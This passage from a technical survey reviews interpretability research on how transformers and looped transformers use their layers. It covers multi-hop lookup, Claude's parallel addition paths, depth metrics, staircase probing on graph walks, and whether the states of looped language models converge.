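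Curth and colleagues suggest that a network which uses its whole depth for ten relations has no layers left for an eleventh. They also think a general-purpose model may be unable to use its early layers for family relations because it needs them to assemble tokens into words. Consistent with this, Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained on arithmetic from scratch used more depth for later steps, whereas fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model made little difference. An ordinary transformer can therefore learn to use more layers for harder problems, but general pretraining seems to produce only a little of this behavior.

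### Looking up one fact after another

Two-hop questions show serial work in more detail. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues first removed questions that a model could answer from only part of the prompt, for example by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

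They read the internal states with a method called Patchscopes, which copies a vector into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe whatever the vector represents. The bridge entity was readable at the end of the song's title, and the answer at the end of the prompt. These are the average layers at which each first appeared, for questions the model got right:

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity | Final answer |
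|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |

Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity in only 46–75% of these cases, so the averages leave out many questions.

Models sometimes failed questions that required combining two facts, even when they knew each fact separately. In four of the six models tested, the bridge entity, which links the two facts, appeared in later layers on these questions than on the ones the model got right. Biran and colleagues suspected that by the time the model had identified a bridge entity such as John Lennon, the layers that store facts about his family had already run. They tested this with back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and runs the model from there. This produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed questions,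 depending on the model and the position patched.

That figure includes every question fixed by at least one pair of layers, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. Chance successes are less likely here than on a multiple-choice test because the model has to produce a specific name. The successful pairs also clustered where expected. For instance, when the researchers patched the last token of the prompt, moving late states into early layers worked best.

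The failures show a practical disadvantage of giving each layer its own weights. If a fact is stored only in the early layers, a second hop that starts in the later layers can't use it. An untied transformer may therefore have to store the same fact twice, which a looped transformer would not have to do because it reuses the same layers.

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity only appeared at the subject's position at layer 5.6. A model that resolved the hops strictly in order couldn't produce the final answer before the first bridge entity. Two-hop questions showed no such inversion. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once and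 that later attention layers select among them.

They chose questions for which the model got the whole chain and each individual fact right, but the model may still have taken a shortcut by associating the subject directly with the final answer. Either way, the number of hops in an MQuAKE question is a poor guide to the number of steps a model takes, which weakens the null result that Csordás and colleagues got on the same dataset.

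A model can also use a chain and a shortcut together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built a more readable substitute for the model's MLP sublayers from units called features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts, and followed which features activated which. Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". A shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin was active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed Texas in the original model and activated California instead, it answered "Sacramento". They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, so this example shows that a model can combine the two but not how often it does.

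### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same paper contains the clearest case of direct computation in a large language model. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths:

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Look up the combination | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | 6 + 9 |
| Partial result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

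The closest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away, so the two partial results together give 95. The rough path can be off by as much as 4 and the answer will still be correct.

The model doesn't correct the 92 to get 95, though the 92 looks like a first draft. The other path works out the last digit from the original numbers, without using the 92, and the model combines the two results once. If the rough path finished a few layers earlier, a lens might show a spread of numbers in the low nineties that later narrowed to 95, which would look like refinement.

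An intervention confirmed that the last-digit lookup affects the output. The "6 + 9" feature is also active when Claude predicts the year in a journal citation, because the volume number and the year before the journal's founding add up to the year of publication. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the "9 + 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The error carried through to the answer, as it does in the series machine for square roots. A network that repeatedly checked its running answer against the original digits could have corrected it.

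Claude's own explanation doesn't mention either path. Asked how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* proposes that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a method similar to adding angles on a clock face. The interpretability company Goodfire found a serial calculation in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass. Both methods are also fixed calculations in which each operation has a distinct function.

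### Putting a number on depth

Several proposals from 2026 try to reduce a model's use of depth to one number. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, want to measure computational depth, the number of layers that influence the prediction. Their proxy uses the logit lens. If $q_l$ is the lens's prediction after layer $l$ and $p$ is the final output, then

$$d_{\text{lens}} = \min\{\,l > l^\star : D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_l) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

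where $l^\star$ is the layer at which the divergence is largest and $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold. Suppose the divergences after seven layers are 5, 8, 6, 3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the threshold is 0.5. The peak is at layer 2, and the first later layer under the threshold is layer 5, so the depth is 5.

Vegesna and Dahal call the proxy imperfect. It measures how deep in the network the prediction appears, which can differ greatly from how many layers contributed to it. A network that did nothing for 90 layers and then looked up the answer would score above 90, as would one whose layers built on each other throughout. The proxy may still be useful for comparing designs, and they report that models with greater depth by this measure needed less computation to reach the same loss.

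*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to every token a model writes. A token counts as "deep-thinking" if the lens's prediction first comes close to the final one in roughly the last 15% of layers. Words like "and" usually settle early, while tokens after a plus or equals sign settle late. Across eight model settings and four benchmarks, responses with a higher share of deep-thinking tokens were more often correct, with an average correlation of 0.69. Each correlation comes from only five groups of responses, and one was −0.66. The correlations also measure which answers are right, so they are little help in identifying which problems are hard. If difficulty raised the share, we would expect a negative correlation, because models get hard problems wrong more often.

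Another measure compares the states themselves. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} s_{ij}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the states after layers $i$ and $j$. This is 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, counting each layer's perfect match with itself. Identical states give 1, and completely dissimilar ones give $L$. For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, the result was between 1.15 and 2.30, which seems to suggest that nearly all the layers are idle.

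Gahtan and colleagues warn against that reading because each state contains everything the earlier layers wrote, so neighbouring states are similar even if every layer writes something unrelated. If the layers' updates are unrelated, $D_{\text{eff}}$ is $2L/(L+1)$ for $L$ layers, which is 1.94 for 32 layers and below 2 at any depth. Fifteen of the 16 models fell below this reference value, largely because their layers' updates resemble one another. That resemblance is mild evidence for a repeated update, though layers can push the state in similar directions for different reasons.

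Cui and Luo (2026) report in *Do Agents Think Deeper?* that when models work as agents, calling tools over several turns, they use more and deeper layers in later turns. Cui and Luo adapted the skipping measure of Csordás and colleagues, which takes the largest effect over all positions in the text. But the text gets longer with every turn, and a maximum over more positions will tend to be larger even if no single step is harder. Comparing easy and hard turns of equal length would separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

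### Serial steps and repeated steps

If a better measure showed that harder problems use more layers, that would be evidence of serial computation, but not necessarily of refinement. In the question about "Imagine", John Lennon is the input to the next lookup, not an approximation to the answer, Yoko Ono. Repeating the spouse lookup would return Lennon and Ono alternately, so the chain never reaches a fixed point. It also contains no internal optimization, because the network doesn't need to score Ono against any other candidate.

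The reverse is possible too, because a network can refine its answer without using noticeably more depth for harder problems. Take the fourth root of 10, which is the square root of the square root. Newton's rule can find √10 first and then take the root of the result, or it can improve both numbers together, using the current estimate of √10 at each update:

| Updates | Estimate of √10 | Estimate of the fourth root |
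|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16667 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 3.16228 | 1.77976 |
| 3 | 3.16228 | 1.77828 |

Refining both roots together takes three updates, only one more than √10 alone. Refining one after the other from the same starting points takes five. If a transformer refined all its intermediate results in parallel like this, each extra step in a problem might add very little depth. An experimenter who erased the inputs could then find that they all stopped mattering at about the same layer, which is what Csordás and colleagues found.

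Difficulty is an equally poor guide to search. The search machine for square roots scores 51 candidates in its first round. A wide enough network could score them all in parallel, using the same number of layers as it needs to score one, so a harder search doesn't necessarily use more layers.

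## Looped transformers trained on tasks with known steps

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, but this design doesn't determine what each pass computes. Several groups have studied this using small networks trained on tasks whose intermediate results are all known, so they can check how far the computation has progressed after each pass.

### The Universal Transformer and a chain of signs

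The design goes back to Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*. If $H^t$ holds the vectors of all the tokens after step $t$, one pass through their block is

$$A^t = \text{Norm}\big((H^{t-1} + P^t) + \text{Attention}(H^{t-1} + P^t)\big)$$

$$H^t = \text{Norm}\big(A^t + \text{Transition}(A^t)\big)$$

Transition serves as the MLP sublayer. The weights in Attention and Transition are the same at every step. $P^t$ is a fixed signal that encodes each token's position and the step number, so the block still receives information about how many passes it has made.

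A halting rule that Alex Graves had devised for older recurrent networks sets how many steps each token gets. At every step, a small learned unit computes a number between 0 and 1 from the token's state. The token halts when the sum of these numbers passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, a token whose numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 halts at the third step. The network then copies the halted token's state forward unchanged while other tokens continue.

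Dehghani and colleagues measured how many steps a looped transformer used on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short stories. Tokens took 2.3 steps on average when the answer depended on one fact in the story, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. So this network used more depth on harder questions, a pattern that is hard to find in ordinary language models. The three-fact stories were also longer, but that probably doesn't explain the increase, since many of their tokens halted after a step or two and only a few ran on. The step counts don't show what the extra steps did. Attention started out spread over the whole story and narrowed to the relevant facts, which could be a gradual refinement of one choice or a series of lookups.

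Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, designed a task in which those two can come apart. The input is a shuffled list of assignments, such as

a = +1; b = −a; e = +b; d = −f; c = +d; f = +e

and the network has to give the value of every variable. Following the chain gives a = 1, then b, e and f = −1, then d and c = 1. Zhang and colleagues compared BERT, a language model with separate layers, with ALBERT, a version that repeats one layer. The chains had 12 variables, but training supplied the correct values for only the first six. BERT did only somewhat better than chance on the seventh variable. ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth and had some success on the ninth.

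Probes at each layer showed the values becoming readable one after another along the chain. The number of resolved variables grew more linearly across layers in ALBERT than in BERT, as one would expect if each pass resolved the next variable. The relation wasn't perfectly linear, though, and BERT also handled longer chains if it was first trained on ordinary text or on chains of varied length.

The models that failed on longer chains seemed to use a shortcut, in which they worked out the end of the chain early and filled in the rest from both ends. When a chain has only plus and minus signs, the last value depends on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even, so a network can find it without following the chain. This direct computation scores the same as the step-by-step method within the training range.

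### Equal depth with fewer weights

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, asked how much of a deep network's ability comes from having many layers and how much from giving each layer its own weights. They compared a block of $L$ layers looped $T$ times with a transformer of $LT$ separate layers. Both have the same effective depth, but the looped model has $1/T$ as many layer weights. The first task was to add 32 three-digit numbers. The second was to hop backwards through a string of letters 32 times, where each hop finds an earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. The third was to solve small arithmetic problems written in symbols.

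| Model | Addition (depth 12) | Hopping (depth 6) | Symbolic arithmetic (depth 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, run once | 0.0% | 49.0% | 24.5% |
| One layer, looped to full depth | 99.6% | 99.5% | 73.2% |
| Separate layers at full depth | 100.0% | 99.6% | 73.2% |

Looping one layer therefore works nearly as well as using separate layers on these tasks. Results on ordinary text are more mixed. A language model with 4 layers looped six times had a worse perplexity than one with 24 separate layers (8.79 against 7.40) and answered fewer factual questions from memory. But it did better on tests that involve tracing variable assignments, scoring 56.9% against the larger model's 47.5%. Saunshi and colleagues conclude that looping favours reasoning over memorization.

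Networks with equal scores can use different methods, and two of their theorems show how different those methods can be. The first shows that a single looped layer, which reuses the same weights on every pass, can combine a sequence of $n$ operations, such as $n$ shuffles of a deck of cards, into one operation in about $\log_2 n$ passes. It combines neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so eight shuffles take three passes instead of the seven needed to combine them one at a time.

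The second theorem matters more for the choice between refinement and direct computation. It shows that one looped layer can reproduce any transformer with $R$ distinct layers, if it has about $R$ times as many attention heads and an MLP about $R$ times as wide. This layer can hold all the original layers side by side, so it could act as a different one on each pass. Weight sharing therefore doesn't guarantee that a wide enough block does the same thing each time.

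### Walking around a cycle of sixteen nodes

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of the two architectures. Its task uses 16 numbered nodes joined in a single cycle. The prompt lists the 16 edges in shuffled order, then gives a start node and a number of hops $H$ between 1 and 15, and the model must name the node where the walk ends. For example, if the list includes 2→9, 11→6, 3→11 and 6→2, a walk of four hops from node 3 passes through 11, 6 and 2 and ends at 9. Each hop needs the result of the one before, and training never supplies the nodes along the way.

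The looped model has a block of 4 layers that runs 8 times, written 4×8, and the untied model has 32 separate layers. The looped model adds a learned signal $\tau_t$ before each pass, where $f$ is the block:

$$x^{(t)} = f\big(x^{(t-1)} + \tau_t\big)$$

The looped model has 3.2 million parameters, and the untied model has 25.7 million. Sesodia and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting weights, called seeds, and counted a run as a success if it reached 80% accuracy at every number of hops. The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

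| Peak learning rate | Looped 4×8, successful seeds | Untied 32 layers, successful seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The second row shows that an untied transformer can learn the task, although the first row alone would suggest otherwise. The looped model's advantage is therefore that it learns over a wider range of learning rates. Some of that advantage may not come from weight sharing, because the looped model also had the signal $\tau_t$ and a different initialization, in which each sublayer's output starts at zero. Supervising the untied model's intermediate layers also helped. With an extra next-token loss at layers 8, 16 and 24, two of five seeds succeeded at the highest learning rate.

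Depth also mattered, since no model with an effective depth of 8 or less succeeded. A 16-layer block run twice failed too, although it had the same effective depth as the 4×8 model. The result was weaker on a harder version with 32 nodes, where one of the three looped runs learned the first six hops, one learned one hop, and one learned none. All three untied runs learned one hop.

### Where the intermediate nodes appear

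Sesodia and colleagues then trained a probe for each hop at each layer, using the state at the position just before the answer. To correct for what a probe can learn by itself, they subtracted the accuracy of a second probe trained on shuffled labels. They called a node decodable if the difference was at least 0.5. The table shows the first layer at which each node on a four-hop walk became decodable, in one run of each kind. All three runs answered every question correctly.

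| Model | First node | Second node | Third node | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped 4×8, rate 0.0003 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Untied, rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied with extra supervision, rate 0.001 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

The looped model moves along the walk a few layers at a time, a pattern the paper calls a staircase. In the untied model, the whole walk appears in the last few layers. Other runs showed the same contrast with some variation. In one untied run, the first node appeared at layer 17, and in another, the answer became decodable one layer before the third node.

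Nobody has explained what the untied model does in the first 25 layers. The probes read only one position in the prompt, so the network could have been processing the edge list at other positions, perhaps joining edges into longer links that make the final walk quick. So the late appearance of the nodes isn't evidence that the earlier layers did nothing useful.

Either way, each node is an input to the next hop, as John Lennon was in the question about "Imagine", rather than an early version of the answer. A researcher looking for gradual improvement in the answer would therefore find little before the last hop, even if the network repeated one operation perfectly. One more hop would lead to a wrong node, so the block also has to stop at the right one, and it apparently does. When the 2×16 model (2 layers run 16 times) had passes left after an eight-hop walk, no further node became decodable.

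The number of hops a looped model made per pass depended on how many passes it had. On eight-hop walks, the 2×16 model made about one hop per pass in two of the three runs examined and finished by pass 12. The 4×8 model, which had exactly as many passes as hops, spent about two passes on the first hop and caught up by making two hops in one later pass. The 8×4 model had only four passes and made several hops in each. Its eight-layer block must either contain the hopping routine more than once or follow longer links, so even here the layers inside a block may do different jobs.

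On a cycle of 16 nodes, twelve hops forwards lead to the same node as four hops backwards, so a model could take the shorter backward route. Sesodia and colleagues checked one 2×16 run for this shortcut. The model in that run took the forward route, since the probes read all twelve forward nodes with a score of at least 0.92, while scores for the three nodes on the backward route peaked at 0.29.

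### Does the network use the staircase?

To find out, Sesodia and colleagues tried two further tests. They first applied the logit lens after each pass. In one run of the 4×8 model, the lens gave the current node after each later pass, and its probability rose from 0.53 at the fourth hop to 1.00 at the seventh. Nodes already visited got almost no probability, although a probe could still read them for about two more passes.

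The lens followed the walk in only one run for each number of passes. In the other runs it showed only the answer, usually near the end. Someone who relied on the lens would have classified those runs as direct computation, even though probes found the intermediate nodes in most of them. In one run, the probes could not decode the second to seventh nodes at any point either, yet the model answered 99% of the eight-hop questions.

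The second test was activation patching. The question about four hops from node 3 has the answer 9, and a second prompt with the same edges but a start at node 0 has the answer 7. After a chosen pass, the experimenter copies the states at two positions, the one just before the answer and the answer's first digit, from the second prompt's computation into the first's. If the rest of the computation depends on those states, the model should answer the first prompt with 7. In tests on six-hop walks, the copied states determined every answer when they were copied after the second pass in two of three runs, and after the sixth pass in the third run.

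This shows that the state at those positions controls the answer, but not that later passes take a node from the state and look up its outgoing edge in the prompt. Both prompts had the same edges, so the copied state could contain other information about the walk that also leads to 7. A stricter test takes the second prompt from a different cycle. If the state after three passes holds only the current node, the remaining three hops should follow the first prompt's edges from that node, giving an answer that mixes the two walks. This mixed answer rose above chance in only one of five runs of the 4×8 model, where it reached 19% (chance is about 6%), and in no run of the 2×16 model.

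The probes give good support to the idea that each pass of the loop reads the current node and follows its edge, but the most demanding intervention gives little. A mixed state might disrupt a network that does work this way, for instance if the copied vector also carries traces of the other cycle's edges. Until someone separates the node from the rest of the state, the intervention's result counts against this simple description.

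These models are also small, with at most 26 million parameters, and were trained on a single artificial task that includes every number of hops. Sesodia and colleagues don't claim that a staircase would form without those conditions, and pretrained looped language models show much less of one.

### Training sets the speed of the loop

Evidence from a different task supports the finding that hops per pass depend on the number of passes available. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped transformers on sequences of shuffles. At each position, the network has to give the combined effect of all the shuffles so far. They measured progress by the pass at which each answer settles:

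$$\tau(n,i) = \min\{k : \hat y_i^{\,t} = \hat y_i^{\,T} \text{ for all } t \ge k\}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the sequence, $\hat y_i^{\,t}$ is the answer read at position $i$ after pass $t$, and $T$ is the last pass. If the largest $\tau$ stays the same for longer sequences, the network is using a shortcut or refining all its answers at once. If it grows like $\log n$, the network is combining elements in pairs. If it grows in proportion to $n$, the network is working through the sequence in order.

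The trained networks worked in order. Correct answers spread from the start of the sequence at a steady rate, and that rate matched the minimum that training required. These are the results for shuffles of four objects:

| Passes allowed in training | Positions solved per pass |
|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4.00 |

The theorem about $\log_2 n$ passes covers this problem, so a faster method exists, but the model didn't learn it. Evidently, we can't reliably predict what a looped transformer will learn from what it can represent.

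Running the loop for more passes than in training raised accuracy up to a point. A model trained with about 8 passes on sequences of 32 shuffles scored 69% at 8 passes, 97% at 16 and 78% at 48. Correct answers spread slowly along the sequence, and the extra passes let them reach the end. Researchers call the later drop in accuracy overthinking.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also warn about layer-skipping tests. In a separate set of 64 looped models trained on simpler tasks, 50 solved enough problems to test, and skipping a single pass never changed any of their correct answers. Yet their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from zero to perfect. Once a network has finished and its state has stopped changing, skipping a pass can't do harm, whatever the earlier passes did. Comparisons between late passes have the same weakness, since passes that don't change the state will look alike.

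Overwriting the state partway through was more informative, as it was for the square-root machines. When the researchers replaced the stored result at a position that the front had already passed, the model that had learned a set of 60 shuffles of five objects restored the right value within one pass. The other three models kept the wrong value almost every time. All four advanced through the sequence at a steady rate, but only the first behaved like Newton's rule, so a network can repeat an operation without correcting its errors.

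The researchers also varied how many layers had their own weights, keeping the effective depth at 12. When they made the untied models narrower to keep the parameter count equal, the untied models did worse, and most failed to learn the 60-shuffle task. When they kept the width equal, as Sesodia and colleagues had done, separate weights did slightly better than fully shared ones on both tasks. So an untied model with more parameters isn't always worse than a looped one of the same depth. Luck also mattered, since only 8 of 22 looped models learned the 60-shuffle task from scratch.

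### Looking up stored facts more than once

In both of those tasks, the prompt contains everything the network needs. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues instead studied chains of facts that the network has to memorize during training, in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026). They invented 2,000 entities linked by 40,000 facts, then trained models on the single facts and on questions that combine two of them. They left about 5% of the facts out of the combined questions, then tested whether the models could combine those facts with one another.

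A 4-layer block run twice learned to do this, but an untied 8-layer model never did. According to the logit lens, the untied model found the entity linking the two facts but failed at the second lookup. This fits Biran and colleagues' explanation of similar failures in large language models, which is that the second lookup begins too late to use facts stored in early layers.

The looped models first memorized their training questions, then learned to answer questions that combined familiar facts in new ways, and only much later learned to combine facts that they had never seen in any combination. In a second experiment with longer chains, one model needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn up to four hops, but very few more to reach 19. Kohli and colleagues conclude that the hard part is discovering the rule for making a hop, which the network can then reuse.

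A model trained with 8 passes learned chains of up to 16 hops, again about two hops per pass. With more passes at test time, it could handle chains of up to 24 hops, but beyond some number of passes, the right answer's margin over the nearest competitor shrank.

Kohli and colleagues also looked for a good rule for when to stop the loop. Stopping when the output hardly changed from one pass to the next often ended the loop too early, because the output could stay almost constant while the probabilities remained spread over many entities. Their better rule also required the network to be confident. Anyone using a lens to test for convergence therefore can't take a flat stretch in the readings as proof that the computation has ended.

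### A loop that never settles

Some looped networks get the right answer without their state converging. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, found an example while developing a method to trace how training examples affect each pass. Researchers commonly estimate one example's influence on another by comparing their gradients, the directions in which each would move the weights. In a looped model, the gradient for the shared weights is a sum of one term per pass, so the influence can also be split by pass.

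They applied this to a one-layer loop that determines whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. The network makes one pass for each digit and gives its answer after the last. On the alternating string 0101…, the influence rose and fell with a period of four passes. The internal state had the same period. Vectors four passes apart had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, and the vectors fell into four groups that the network cycled through in order.

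The running count of ones in 0101… is even, odd, odd, even, and then the pattern repeats. A network that tracked whether the count was even or odd, adding one digit per pass, would show the same cycle, which may explain why the period is four. Kaissis and colleagues replaced the network's output head with a table that assigns an answer to each of the four groups. The table was right on all the alternating strings they held back for testing, and on about 93% of the other 40-digit strings in the test set. The four groups are therefore a good summary of the network's state for most inputs but an incomplete one.

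On Sudoku, harder puzzles needed more passes, and the same method showed that training examples influenced later passes for longer on these puzzles. But the method measures when training examples matter, so it can't show whether the network tries digits and removes the wrong ones, as one might expect, or fills in forced digits one after another.

### What a detector could look for

These analyses were possible because the intermediate values were known. A researcher who knows that the walk should go through nodes 11, 6 and 2 can train a probe for each node and check whether they appear in that order. When a network's algorithm is unknown, the researcher has no list of steps to look for. Even with a list, probes can miss the steps, as they did in one run.

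Where the steps are visible, they are evidence only of an iterative algorithm. Each node in the cycle has exactly one outgoing edge, so the network never has alternatives to compare, and following the edge requires no objective. Patching changed the answer by changing the state of the walk. There was no score that patching could have overwritten to make the network select a rejected node.

A staircase wouldn't rule out search either. Suppose each node had several outgoing edges and the task was to reach a named target. Probes trained only on nodes on the correct route could show the same staircase whether the network followed that route directly or also evaluated other routes and discarded them. Distinguishing the two would require probes for nodes off the route and for whatever value the network uses to rank routes.

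The looped models that Kohli and colleagues trained were able to reuse a stored fact on a later pass. A looped network could likewise reuse a routine for scoring candidates, but none of these tasks rewarded learning one.

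## Looped language models

The looped networks described so far were small, and each learned a single artificial task. Several groups have trained looped models on ordinary text and released them. Text doesn't come with a list of correct intermediate steps, so researchers have instead checked whether these models' internal state settles as the loop continues, and searched it for partial results.

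### Prelude, loop and coda

Most of these models have three parts. A prelude of ordinary layers turns the text into a vector for each token, a block of layers runs repeatedly on an internal state, and a coda of ordinary layers turns the last state into next-token probabilities. In *Solve the Loop* (2026), Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad write the general form as

$$e = P(x), \qquad h_{t+1} = R(h_t, e), \qquad p = C(h_T)$$

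where $P$ is the prelude, $R$ the repeated block, $C$ the coda and $T$ the number of loops. Supplying $e$ again on every pass is called input injection.

Huginn, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, has 3.5 billion parameters. Its initial state $h_0$ is random noise, so the loop gets all its information about the text through injection. Each training step draws a new number of loops and backpropagates through only the last eight. Parcae, by Hayden Prairie and colleagues, has a similar layout. Sean McLeish and colleagues retrofitted loops into existing models, including Llama and OLMo-2.

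*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, which has a different design. Its whole stack runs four times, starting from the token vectors, with no prelude, coda or input injection. The training loss includes the prediction at the end of every loop.

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared eight looped models, including these five:

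| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Loops in training | Input injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn 3.5B | 2, 4, 2 | Random, mean 32 | Yes |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 4, 6, 4 | Random, mean 16 | Yes |
| Parcae 1.3B | 8, 8, 8 | Random, mean 8 | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | Always 4 | No |
| Ouro 2.6B | 0, 48, 0 | Always 4 | No |

The amount of computation per loop varies widely between models. Huginn reaches an effective depth of 68 layers with sixteen loops, while the larger Ouro model reaches 192 with four.

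More loops help at first, but the gains soon run out. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, had Ouro 1.4B answer school math word problems from GSM8K without writing out any reasoning. Accuracy rose from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four, and nearly all the gain came from the second loop. That loop also improved scores on tests with no arithmetic, so it probably does something more general than a second step of calculation.

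Ouro gets worse when it runs more than four loops. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026), a study of compressed looped models, found that Ouro 1.4B's accuracy was between 12 and 15 percentage points lower with six loops than with four. The retrofitted OLMo-2 kept its accuracy as the number of loops changed.

Looped models do better than models with separate layers on some benchmarks and worse on others. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compared an ordinary model with two looped ones, all with an effective depth of 112 and trained on 500 billion tokens. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the ordinary model scored 53.2%, the Ouro-style one 51.3% and the Huginn-style one 50.5%. The order reversed on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, where the Huginn-style model scored 59.7, the Ouro-style one 57.7 and the ordinary one 56.8.

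### Does the state settle?

The simplest loop that can settle is the rule $x \to ax + b$. With $b = 2$ and a start at 0, the size of $a$ decides what happens:

| $a$ | State after 0 to 4 passes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 | Approaches 4 |
| 1 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Drifts at a constant speed |
| 1.5 | 0, 2, 5, 9.5, 16.25 | Runs away |

Unless $a$ is 1, the rule has a fixed point at $b/(1-a)$, and each pass multiplies the distance from it by $a$. When $a$ is 0.5, each pass halves that distance. When $a$ is 1.5, the rule still has a fixed point, at −4, but each pass moves the state further from it.

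In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four language models for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K problems. They took the last state as an approximate fixed point and measured how far each earlier state was from it. Huginn, Parcae (770 million parameters) and a retrofitted Llama approached it within a few loops, while Ouro 1.4B kept drifting.

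As with the lens curves, the distance in this test ends at zero by definition. Even under the drifting rule with $a = 1$, the distance would fall in a straight line from 256 to 0. The evidence for convergence is that the other three models' curves dropped early and then stayed flat. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the change from each loop to the next. That change shrank in Huginn and in all four sizes of Parcae tested.

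Tokens in the same text can converge at very different times. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, counted a token in Huginn as converged once its state changed by less than 2% in every later loop. Later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones, and a token's position in the text correlated only weakly with its convergence time (0.14).

A state that settles from one loop to the next can still change within each loop. Suppose a loop has two layers. The first halves the state and the second adds 3. The loop's fixed point is 6, but the state goes from 6 to 3 and back to 6 on every pass. Blayney and colleagues prove more generally that if the whole block has reached a fixed point, the state after each of its layers has reached one too, and these points can differ. In retrofitted Llama, they saw the layers move the state along the same path on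 every loop and return it to where it started.

### Why injection matters

When $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 2, a start at 10 gives 10, 7, 5.5, 4.75 and so on, which approaches 4 just as a start at 0 does. With $a$ held at 0.5, the limit depends only on $b$, not on the starting value. Changing $b$ from 2 to 4 moves the fixed point from 4 to 8.

Input injection has the role of $b$. Huginn can afford to forget its random start because the text arrives again on every pass. In Ouro the text enters only as the starting state, so a loop that reached the same fixed point from every start would lose the question. (A more complicated rule can have several fixed points, and the start could then determine which one it reaches.)

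Blayney and colleagues tested this in untrained 12-layer models. No version was stable without injection. Adding it stabilized most of them, but not the one with the arrangement of normalization steps that Ouro uses.

For a state with thousands of numbers, a matrix replaces $a$. Blayney and colleagues write the update as

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + N(h_t, e)$$

where $N$ contains the nonlinear work of the attention and MLP sublayers. The spectral radius of $A$ is the size of its largest eigenvalue, which sets how quickly repeated multiplication by $A$ shrinks or stretches a vector in the long run. Without injection, $A$ simply copies the state and the radius is exactly 1. In three retrofitted models it was 0.45, 0.48 and 0.52. At 0.48, five loops would leave about 2.5% of a disturbance.

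That calculation ignores $N$, where most of the computation happens, so a radius below 1 doesn't guarantee that the full model converges. Blayney and colleagues also report a radius of 0.24 for Huginn, but warn that the equation doesn't hold for it because Huginn rescales its state as it runs.

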